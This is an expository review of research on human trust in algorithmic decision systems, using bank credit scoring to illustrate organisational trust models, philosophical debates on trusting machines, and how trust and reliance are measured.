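# Human trust in AI decision systems: models from organisational research and the evidence on algorithmic decisions

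## What does it mean to trust an automated decision?

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or gives a score or recommendation to a person who decides. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, judges in some countries consult them before granting bail, and doctors consult them about diagnosis and treatment. Researchers in fields including psychology, ergonomics, information systems, management and law study whether people trust these systems and how well that trust matches what the systems can do. They take much of their vocabulary from organisational researchers, who have studied for decades why an employee trusts a manager or one firm trusts another.

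Organisational researchers distinguish between trusting a system, relying on it and finding it trustworthy, because a person can do any one of these without the others. In ordinary speech, the three mean much the same thing.

### A credit score and the people around it

The first credit scoring models were already more than fifty years old in 1997, according to a bulletin issued that year by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in an examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, explains how scoring models work. In application scoring, the lender gives points for items on the form, such as income, length of employment and time at the current address, and adds them up. Credit bureaus offer more general scores. The classic FICO score, the best known in the United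 States, runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within the next 24 months.

A score on its own only ranks borrowers. To turn it into a probability, a bank has to compare it with how its own borrowers repaid. In the FDIC's example, the bureau's chart leads a bank to expect one bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank finds five. A bank also chooses a cut-off, the score below which it will not lend. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more losses, so where to set it is a business judgement. Some banks also have a person review applications that score within a set band.

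Suppose a loan officer sees a score and a recommendation on a screen and has to approve or refuse a loan. The officer is the operator, the person who uses the system's output to decide about someone else's case. The applicant is the decision subject. The bank bought or built the system and set the cut-off, and the regulator examines it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, described similar roles for machine learning systems in general. In their loan scenario, however, senior employees have fixed the rules for acting on the output, so Tomsett and colleagues regard those employees as the real decision-makers, while the person facing the customer "simply communicates the decision to the applicant".

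How much the officer decides varies. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues reported in *AI's impact on banking* (2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. In a summary of 13 workshops from the same month, the ECB found that AI credit scoring supports human decision-makers, but that banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans completely.

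### Definitions of trust

Most later work starts from a definition that comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of another (the trustee), in the expectation that the trustee will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. The clause about monitoring matters for supervised work, because a willingness that lasts only while the trustor can watch and correct the trustee is not trust in this sense.

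Three years later, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared how different disciplines use the word "trust" and found a shared core. They defined trust as a state of mind in which a person intends "to accept vulnerability" because they expect good things from another party's intentions or behaviour. Trust requires both risk and interdependence, where interdependence means that one party cannot get what it wants without relying on the other. They state explicitly that trust is neither a behaviour nor a choice, though it can cause both and result from both.

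Researchers on automation also draw heavily on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an attitude, meaning a person's view that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. The term follows a standard scheme in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An attitude therefore comes one step before the intention in the other two definitions. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, proposes that people weigh trust as an attitude against perceived risk and so arrive at trust as an intention. The loan officer can think well of the scoring system without being ready to lend on its output, or be ready to lend and still not do so.

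### The 1995 model

Mayer and colleagues built a causal model of trust between people in organisations around their definition. The model begins with the trustor's propensity to trust, a general readiness that Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait and that differs with personality, upbringing and culture. Before an employee knows anything about a new manager, the employee's trust depends only on this propensity.

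As the trustor learns about the trustee, they form beliefs about the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A manager who consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in the trustor's eyes unless the trustor accepts that principle. Together, these beliefs make up perceived trustworthiness.

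Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, as Mayer and colleagues show with the case of a possible mentor. An honest and very capable mentor who has no attachment to a junior colleague may never hear about that colleague's mistakes, because the colleague fears the mentor would use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who does not understand the company's politics could damage the colleague's career. A shortfall in any one quality can therefore undermine trust, but it is unclear how large the shortfall must be. An able manager who treats others badly but favours one employee may or may not win that employee's trust, depending partly on the employee's general propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the two deal with each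 other directly.

A supervisor who trusts a subordinate takes on risk only when acting on that trust, for example by handing over an important account. Mayer and colleagues call this step "risk taking in relationship" and propose a threshold for it. If *T* is the level of trust, which depends on the three beliefs and on propensity, and *R* is the perceived risk of the situation, the trustor acts when *T* > *R*. Perceived risk here covers the stakes and the odds, apart from anything the trustor believes about this particular trustee. A loan officer with one settled opinion of the scoring system might therefore follow it readily on a small credit card but hesitate over a large business loan. Mayer and colleagues give no common scale for measuring trust and risk, so the inequality predicts only that more trust, or less at stake, makes the act more likely.

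In this account, the result of the act affects trust only by changing those beliefs. If a subordinate botches a task critical to the manager's own performance, the manager may blame poor ability, or a lack of goodwill or integrity, and begin the next round with a lower opinion of the subordinate.

This loop works poorly in credit scoring. A FICO score covers the two years after scoring, so the officer may wait that long to learn how an approval turned out. The officer learns nothing from refusals, because there is no loan to repay or default on. An officer could therefore spend an entire career trusting a system that turns down good borrowers.

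### Trust and trustworthiness

Beliefs about a trustee can be wrong, so we need to distinguish trust, which belongs to the trustor, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the trustee. Either can change without the other. The FDIC's chapter lists several ways in which a scoring model can become less reliable without any visible change. The bank may apply it to a kind of customer it was not designed for. A model fitted to years of growth may also predict badly in a recession, when people pay their mortgage or car loan first and their credit card last. A bank officer who learned to trust the scores in good years would keep trusting them for a while, seeing no new reason to doubt them even though they had become much less reliable.

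A vendor's reputation is a poor substitute for evidence that its model is reliable. The FDIC told its examiners to look closely at banks that had treated a vendor's general acceptance in the industry as proof of reliability without doing their own comprehensive review.

### Cooperation, predictability and reliance

Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from behaviour that only resembles it. An employee may work smoothly with a coworker they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for harming them. This looks like trust from outside, but the employee perceives no risk. Cooperation can also look like trust when a person has no alternative.

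The loan officer may be in this position. Banks call a decision that departs from the cut-off an override, and regulators discourage frequent overrides. The FDIC regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off at all, and the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring that its examiners had found. They have good reason, since a bank cannot tell whether its scoring works if staff keep overruling it. But an observer who sees an officer follow nearly every score learns about the bank's policy and very little about the officer's trust. The policy may even reverse the risk in the 1995 model by making it safer for the officer to follow the score, whatever they think of it. If a borrower with a high score defaults, the officer has followed the rules, whereas a default after an override leaves the officer with a decision to defend.

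Applicants, too, may cooperate by filling in the form without trusting the system that scores them. The FDIC notes that bureau scores are available to every lender, so a person who dislikes being scored may have nowhere else to borrow.

People can predict what someone or something will do without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues imagine a superior who always "shoots the messenger". Subordinates know exactly what this superior will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. Trust would require a willingness to be vulnerable, and the superior's predictability removes that willingness. A loan officer might likewise notice that the system marks down every applicant with a short employment history. The officer could guess the next score and still consider it a bad guide to who will repay.

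Not every risk involves trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no identifiable other party. They say the farmer's opinion of weather forecasters' accuracy affects only the farmer's perception of the risk. A credit score is also a forecast, so on a strict reading of the 1995 article, the officer's opinion of its accuracy would affect only perceived risk, unless a scoring system can count as a trustee even though it has no intentions.

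Reliance is the observable act of following or using a system's output. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. Reliance varies in degree. An officer who reworks every application by hand before accepting the score takes little risk on it, even if the final decision agrees with the score each time.

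Current work keeps this distinction. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, separates willingness to accept vulnerability from acting on advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure the two, adds that neither a person's attitude nor the fact that they followed the advice shows whether it was correct in that case.

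People can even rely more on a source they trust less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers kept them from asking the experts and didn't keep them from asking the AI. The evidence comes from interviews and from sessions in which students thought aloud, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

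European law has had to decide whether belief in an automated score or reliance on it counts. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies credit scores to banks. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that, according to the German court that referred the dispute, a score that was too low led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a score is itself an automated decision, which data protection law prohibits in principle, if lenders give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The court's test therefore depends on whether lenders rely on the score, regardless of whether anyone at the bank believes in it.

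### Three kinds of trustor

The officer and the applicant deal with the same system but have different things to lose from it. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) surveys 102 articles and organises them around five challenges that AI poses for trust, including accuracy, automation and the mass extraction of data. It then maps what each challenge puts at risk for domain experts, end users and society. Its definition of trust is close to that of Rousseau and colleagues, and includes AI systems as possible trustees. Accepting vulnerability is central to that definition, so it matters who is vulnerable and to what.

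Domain experts, such as loan officers, may have to explain and justify an output that they do not understand. They are accountable for its accuracy and fairness, so they risk their reputation and possibly a lawsuit, and over time they may lose the skill to do the job without the system. Lockey and colleagues use "end users" for the people whom the output directly affects, which in the credit case means the applicant, not the loan officer. These people face wrong or discriminatory outcomes, loss of control over personal data, and decisions whose basis they cannot discover. One example in the review is motor insurance, where companies reportedly judge the risk of a claim from thousands of data points, including whether a customer drinks tap or bottled water, and no ordinary customer could reconstruct that judgement. Society, the third group, includes regulators. It is vulnerable to bias that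 becomes entrenched across a population, failures that spread from one system to others, and regulation that is always out of date because technology companies know so much more than the authorities.

A change that reassures one group can leave another worse off. If the bank raises its cut-off, fewer loans go bad and the officer has fewer defaults to explain, but more applicants who would have repaid are refused credit. Groups can also disagree about how open the system should be. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system could game it.

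"Trust in AI" refers to several relationships. Mayer and colleagues argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?", and with automated decisions one also has to ask who is trusting. Their model covers one particular trustor's trust in one particular trustee within an organisation and excludes trust across a whole social system, so it fits the loan officer better than it fits the public or the regulator.

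The research is similarly uneven. Lockey and colleagues found that most studies looked at a single group, usually end users or domain experts. Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 were experiments, in which participants typically played a user or had no definite role. Volunteers in a simulated loan decision, for example, have neither a loan officer's liability for the loan nor an applicant's need for the money.

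## Do ability, benevolence and integrity apply to an algorithm?

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies only when the trustor can identify the other party and that party is "perceived to act and react with volition" toward the trustor. Volition is the capacity to choose what to do. A manager chooses how to treat an employee, and may choose differently after learning that the employee is careless. A credit score changes when the data on the form change, but loan officers do not think it chooses how to treat them.

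The word "perceived" makes the condition depend on the trustor's belief, so a system with no will of its own could meet it if people treated it as having one. Lee and See expected people to attribute intentions to automation as it grew more sophisticated and took on human features such as speech. On this reading, the 1995 definition could cover a lender's chatbot but exclude a number on a screen, even if the same model produced both.

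People act differently when they believe they are dealing with a person. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator, though the same controller did the work. Participants who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed operator, but this belief made no difference when they knew they were dealing with a machine. Participants' trust was also more closely linked to whether they handed over the pump when they were dealing with the automatic controller than when they thought they were dealing with a person. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible when they work with a machine and share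 responsibility when they work with a person.

### What the beliefs could mean for a credit score

Ability is the easiest of the three to apply to an algorithm. In the 1995 model, ability means competence in a particular domain, and a score's accuracy is also specific to a domain. An algorithm may rank credit card customers well but small firms badly. The bank can compare the ranking with later repayments, at least among its borrowers, so the officer's belief about the algorithm's ability is about something the bank can measure.

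Benevolence is harder to apply to a scoring model, which has no wishes or attachment to anyone. But the model has an objective, which is to predict the outcome its developers chose, and one can ask whose interests that objective serves. The FICO score predicts serious arrears, which cost lenders money. Arrears hurt borrowers too, but the score doesn't measure whether a loan would benefit the applicant. The loan officer and the applicant can reach different conclusions about whether the objective serves their interests.

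An algorithm whose objective suits the trustor is still not benevolent. A benevolent manager may shield an employee from the consequences of a mistake, but a scorecard gives the same points to everyone with the same entries on the form. Any exception for an applicant who fell behind on payments during an illness would have to come from the loan officer.

A fixed scorecard has an advantage on integrity because it applies its rules more consistently than most managers do. But the trustor must also find the rules acceptable. An applicant who has just moved to take a better job may object to losing points for a short time at the current address, even if the lender applies that rule to everyone. Integrity also depends on whether the trustee's actions match its words. Here the words are the bank's, in its advertising and lending policy, so a mismatch reflects on the bank's integrity rather than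 the scorecard's.

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) reach much the same view in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. They write that ability translates reasonably well into functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software".

### Translations for machines

Researchers who wanted to use the 1995 beliefs for machines therefore reworded them. Lee and See base trust in automation on performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. Purpose is why its developers built it, and whether people use it as intended.

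Operators can reason from one of these bases of trust to another. An officer who understands how a score works can guess how it will do with an unfamiliar kind of customer more easily than one who knows only its past results. Lee and See add that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but is fragile when it has only one.

However, an algorithm can do well on purpose without showing any benevolence. Suppose a vendor builds a score to find the borrowers who will pay the most interest and fees, and a bank uses it for that. The bank is using the score as its designers intended, but the score reflects no goodwill toward the applicant. Lee and See were writing mainly about operators such as pilots and plant staff, who usually want the automation to do what its designers meant it to do. In lending, the applicant has the most to lose and may want something else. Process can differ from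 integrity in a similar way, because an algorithm can suit the operator's goals and still apply principles that the applicant rejects.

McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, went further and removed anything that presupposes a will. They replaced competence with functionality, the belief that a technology has the capability or features to do what the user needs. They replaced integrity with reliability, the belief that it will consistently operate properly, and benevolence with helpfulness, the belief that it provides adequate and responsive help. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, later presented definitions and measures of trust in technology and tested the measures empirically.

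Helpfulness retains very little of the meaning of benevolence. McKnight and colleagues say that helpfulness refers to the technology's own help function. A loan officer may find a good help menu useful, but the applicant never sees it.

Researchers also disagree about where reliability belongs. McKnight and colleagues discuss it as the counterpart of integrity, but their table of definitions pairs it with predictability, which Mayer and colleagues had argued is not enough for trust. Lee and See include it in performance, their counterpart of ability. Evans, Akrong and Wensley, in *Perceived Factors of Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, think consistency over time probably belongs to integrity and object to measures that mix it into ability. So if a survey respondent agrees that a system is reliable, one researcher may count the answer as a belief about ability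 and another as a belief about integrity. That difference alone could lead two studies to different conclusions about how much integrity matters.

| Belief about a person (1995) | Lee and See | McKnight and colleagues | Question about a credit score | What the translations lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Functionality | How accurately does it rank this kind of borrower? | Little |
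| Benevolence | Purpose | Helpfulness | Whose interests does its objective serve? | Goodwill towards a particular person |
| Integrity | Process | Reliability | Which principles does it follow, and how consistently? | The trustor's judgement that the principles are acceptable |

Some researchers kept both vocabularies and asked when each works better. They call ability, benevolence and integrity human-like beliefs, and functionality, helpfulness and reliability system-like beliefs. People can tell these six beliefs apart, at least for a product they use. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight analysed data from Facebook users and found that a model treating the six as separate fitted best. Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011), in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, then compared how well the two sets predicted outcomes for users of Facebook,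 a recommendation agent and the database program Microsoft Access, which they ranked from most to least human-like.

The clearest result comes from *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015), which studied two technologies that differed in how human they seemed. Human-like beliefs had stronger effects on the outcomes for the more human-like technology, and system-like beliefs had stronger effects for the other. If that holds in lending, a bank that puts a friendly chat window in front of an old scorecard could make customers' beliefs about its benevolence matter more without changing the scorecard's objective. Those beliefs could be false and still predict what customers do.

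### The objection that people only rely on machines

McKnight and colleagues dispute the claim by Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) that "people trust people, not technology". They point out that pilots say they trust their radar and printers say they trust a copier. They also argue that trust often has little to do with goodwill. A patient choosing a brain surgeon looks mainly for skill, since almost every surgeon will try to operate well. This example does not fit their case well, however, because the patient can concentrate on skill only if they already take the surgeon's good intentions for granted.

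Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) sets out the objection in detail. Ryan was responding to the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which in 2019 had extended the idea of trustworthiness from designers and organisations to the AI technology itself. Ryan breaks "A trusts B to do X" into components. A has confidence that B will do X, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. AI can meet all these conditions. But A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act from a certain kind of motive.

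Philosophers disagree about whether trust depends on the trustee's motive. On what Ryan calls the affective account, the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill towards them. AI has no emotions, so it cannot act this way. On the normative account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what it ought to do. Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet this condition either, because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. The rational account ignores motive and treats trust as a prediction of what the trustee will do. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. These arguments don't give people a reason to distrust AI, since people can rely on many things that they neither trust nor distrust.

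Ryan's concern is partly practical, because talk of trusting AI may mislead people about what it can do and divert responsibility from the companies that develop and use it. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that the scoring system made a mistake, the applicant may not think to ask who chose the data or set the cut-off.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose view Ryan discusses, allows for "quasi trust" in machines that appear to people as something like another person. Ryan accepts that people can have this attitude but calls it misplaced trust. The 1995 article is closer to Coeckelbergh here, since its condition also depends on the trustor's perception. Organisational researchers mostly want to know which state of mind leads someone to take a risk, and misplaced trust can do that as well as any other kind. Ryan wants to know whether machines are the kind of thing people can properly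 trust. Researchers can agree with Ryan and still measure people's trust in a scoring system, provided that nobody takes a high rating for benevolence as evidence that the system is benevolent.

Another reply appeals to ordinary speech. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to commentators, observes that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. It argues that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and cars cannot betray anyone, then all these speakers are mistaken and the philosopher must explain why. This demand is fair but does not settle much, because ordinary speakers use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, so their usage cannot show that the distinction between the two is useless.

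Other philosophers have tried to show that people can expect something of a machine, in the moral sense, without supposing that it has goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* describes the account of Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, which derive either from its designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. A system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of obligation is maximally trustworthy, and goodwill, where it exists, only adds to trustworthiness. On this account, a credit score that misranks borrowers fails to do what it should, which is a more serious complaint than that it surprised its user. But the lender and the vendor decided what the score should do, so an applicant could agree that it fulfils its function perfectly and still have no reason to welcome it.

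### Contracts and the people behind the system

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "contractual trust" to describe trust in a machine without attributing motives to it. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), contractual trust rests on the belief that the AI will uphold an explicit contract specifying what it is expected to do. A contract for a credit score might state that the score ranks applicants for consumer loans by their risk of default, to a given level of accuracy, and uses no data on ethnicity. Such a contract specifies what people are trusting the score to do, and the bank can test whether the score meets it.

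The belief can still be wrong, because a person may expect a system to keep to its contract for reasons unrelated to how good it is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also use the term warranted trust, which the *Systematic Review* defines as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. An officer who trusts an accurate score only because the vendor is famous happens to be right, but the trust is unwarranted, and the officer would trust a bad score from the same vendor just as much.

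A contract can include principles as well as accuracy, so it covers part of integrity. It covers less of benevolence, because applicants do not usually help write the terms, and a system can meet all of them while serving only the lender.

The remaining option is to look for goodwill and principles in the people behind the algorithm. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions but say it "embodies the intentionality of the designers". Someone at the vendor chose what the score should predict, and someone at the bank decided how to use the result. Both have motives and can break promises, so benevolence and integrity apply to them in the usual sense. Ryan, too, accepts that the people and organisations behind AI matter, and objects only to placing trust in the technology.

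But these people may have different motives. A vendor's staff may have carefully built a score for one purpose, and a bank may then use it for another. An applicant can believe the designers meant well without knowing the bank's intentions. Trust in the organisation that runs a system is a separate question, with its own evidence.

### Which beliefs go with trust in practice

In *Trust in algorithmic decision-making systems in health*, Martens, De Wolf and De Marez adapted the 1995 beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity for a survey of 1,082 people in Flanders in June 2020. The sample matched the Flemish population in age, gender and education. Respondents read short descriptions of two systems. IBM Watson Oncology recommends cancer treatments to hospital specialists, while ADA Health is a smartphone chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Patients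 bear the consequences of both systems' advice, but only ADA's users can stop using the system by closing the app.

Martens and colleagues turned ability into perceived accuracy and merged benevolence and integrity into perceived fairness. They added perceived control, meaning whether respondents felt they would have enough say over their data and over how the developers and the company behaved. They estimated how strongly each belief predicted trust with the other two held constant. The coefficients below are standardised, so a value of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on a belief were, on average, half a standard deviation higher on trust.

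| | IBM Watson Oncology | ADA Health |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 0.401 | 0.464 |
| Perceived fairness | 0.498 | 0.437 |
| Perceived control | 0.090 | 0.201 |
| Share of variation in trust explained | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| Average trust, out of 100 | 62.1 | 54.7 |

Accuracy and fairness were the strongest predictors for both systems. Fairness ranked first for Watson and accuracy for ADA, but neither predictor differed statistically significantly between the systems. Control mattered significantly more for ADA than for Watson. Control is an odd addition to a model based on the 1995 article, whose definition of trust does not depend on it. In that model, a patient who gains control over their data faces less risk and so needs less trust.

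The result supports the idea that people want more from a medical algorithm than accuracy. It cannot show whether they want benevolence or integrity, because the fairness questions cover both. One is about whether the company is fair, which could mean that it cares about patients or that it follows decent rules. Respondents were also rating more than the software. The three trust questions were about the data, the developers and the company, and so were the questions about fairness and control. Martens and colleagues did this deliberately, because they regard a decision system as a combination of technology and people. They adjusted for the overlap between the questions, but someone who likes IBM may still rate it highly on everything.

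Most respondents could have had little direct knowledge of how accurate either system was. Only 30 had heard of ADA. For Watson, two general attitudes, towards the use of health data by algorithms and towards the risks of AI, explained 61.7% of the variation in perceived accuracy. Ratings of accuracy and fairness were also correlated, at 0.77 for Watson. Respondents may have answered several questions from one broad impression of each system. Martens and colleagues say that they did not set out to establish causes, so the table does not show how much trust would rise if a system were made fairer. A study they cite gives another reason for caution. Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found that telling people how accurate a system for predicting reoffending was did not affect whether they chose to use it.

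Researchers have not agreed on what people are trusting when they trust AI. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026), a scoping review of 57 peer-reviewed studies, found that researchers variously treat AI as human-like, as a technology or as a stand-in for its provider. It identified five bases of trust: cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive. The 1995 beliefs in ability, benevolence and integrity are clearly related to the cognitive and moral bases, but they leave out trust that comes from institutions. A scoping review maps a field without pooling results, so this one cannot establish which basis matters most.

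Generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, makes beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity harder to separate. Evans and colleagues apply all three to generative AI in a conceptual paper with no new data. A user can ask a chatbot dozens of questions in an hour, and so can judge its ability much faster than a colleague's. But the wording of a question affects the answer, and a user who phrases it to suit their own opinion may get agreement and mistake it for competence. When users judge benevolence and integrity, Evans and colleagues expect them to confuse the AI's apparent values with those of its developers or the organisation that deployed it.

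They also cite a warning from Singh and Mayer (2024) that if people see an AI as malevolent, greater ability could make them trust it less. For example, a loan applicant who thinks the lender uses its model to find customers it can overcharge has more reason to fear an accurate model than an inaccurate one. This is a reason to measure benevolence as well as accuracy.

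## How is trust in an algorithm measured?

Researchers can observe reliance directly, but to measure trust they usually have to ask people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Physiological signals are hard to interpret, because a person's heart rate may rise from stress unrelated to trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

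### The Jian scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), they asked university students how closely various words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. They then grouped the words statistically and used the groups to write twelve statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

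Five of the statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, its action will have a harmful outcome, the respondent is wary of it, and the respondent is suspicious of its intent, action or output. The other seven are favourable: the respondent is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable.

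To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five negative statements by subtracting each from 8, then average all twelve answers. A loan officer who gives every negative statement a 2 and every positive one a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

The statements fit the definitions of trust loosely. None is about willingness to be vulnerable, and several, such as "the system is reliable", describe perceived trustworthiness. Familiarity differs from both, since an officer can distrust a system because they know it well. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found that the familiarity item had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale. It is also unclear what a respondent would mean by calling a scorecard underhanded.

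Jian and colleagues did not validate the scale. Reviewers for a database of trust scales at George Mason University credit the scale's development with 6 of 13 recommended steps. The missing steps include defining trust and testing reliability. The reviewers also note that the students rated single words, and that the original paper does not report how these became statements.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States, who each watched one video of an AI system performing well and one of a different system failing. The failing system was either a chatbot that gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown, or an automated car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A statistical model with one dimension fitted people's ratings badly. Separating trust and distrust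 improved the fit, though one indicator of fit still missed the usual standard. Trust and distrust were strongly but not perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −0.70.

If trust and distrust are separate, people with very different views can have similar average scores. An officer who answers 4 to everything has no strong views and scores 4.0, while one who answers 6 to everything is both impressed and wary and scores 4.3. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but they could not rule out that negative wording alone had produced the split, and they consider the overall score usable.

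Studies disagree on whether the Trust in Automated Systems Survey inflates trust ratings. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, which tested an aid for judging weather hazards in aviation, found no such skew. Studies are also hard to compare because many reword the questionnaires they borrow (more than half of publications, by an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite) and few check the new version.

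Despite these faults, scores on the scale do vary with how well a system behaves. McGrath and colleagues gave people short stories about AI applications. In one, a virtual assistant recommended a phone plan that either suited the customer or had poor reception and too little data. Average trust in the assistant was 5.03 when the plan suited the customer and 3.38 when it did not.

McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three items, which measure how far respondents have confidence in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. In a later study, one version of the assistant put companies that had paid for placement at the top of its list. Average trust was 2.92 for this version and 5.30 for the honest one, although none of the three items is about integrity. The short form can therefore show that people trust a system less, but not which belief about it has changed.

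### Scales made for AI

Newer questionnaires differ in what they count as trust. The eleven-item Trust in AI Scale by Choung, David and Ross (2023) draws on the 1995 model's beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. According to *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the scale merges benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and calls the belief in ability "functionality trust". *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started from a wider pool of items that also covered emotional warmth and whether the system gives sources that users can trace.

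De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a six-item scale with data from 1,000 US respondents. They named its two parts "closeness" and "reliance". The name "reliance" is confusing because the scale records what people say about themselves, not whether they follow a model's output. One item reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". The whole sentence expresses caution, but De Duro and colleagues suspect that some people responded only to the opening clause, which expresses trust. They kept the item in the final scale.

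### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

Behavioural studies usually ask participants to decide alone, then show them the system's advice and let them change their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, found that 20 used this procedure. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share that participants change after seeing it. Agreement alone is a poor measure of the system's influence, because a participant who ignores the system will still agree with it whenever both reach the same answer.

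When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer first estimates an applicant's chance of default at 40%, sees the system's estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

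A high weight does not necessarily make the final estimate more accurate. If the applicant's true chance of default were 45%, the officer's estimate would have started 5 points off and ended 10 points off.

### One hundred loan decisions

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers also need to know which answers were correct. Suppose a loan officer and a system each answer yes or no on 100 cases. They agree at first on 70 and disagree on 30, and the officer reconsiders only those 30.

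| First answers | Cases | What the officer does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | Keeps the answer | 62 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the system right | 18 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the officer right | 12 | Switches in 9 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | Switches in 24 | 80 |

Alone, the officer would be right in 62 + 12 = 74 cases and the system in 62 + 18 = 80. Together they are also right in 80. An officer who chose the correct answer in every disagreement would be right in 62 + 30 = 92.

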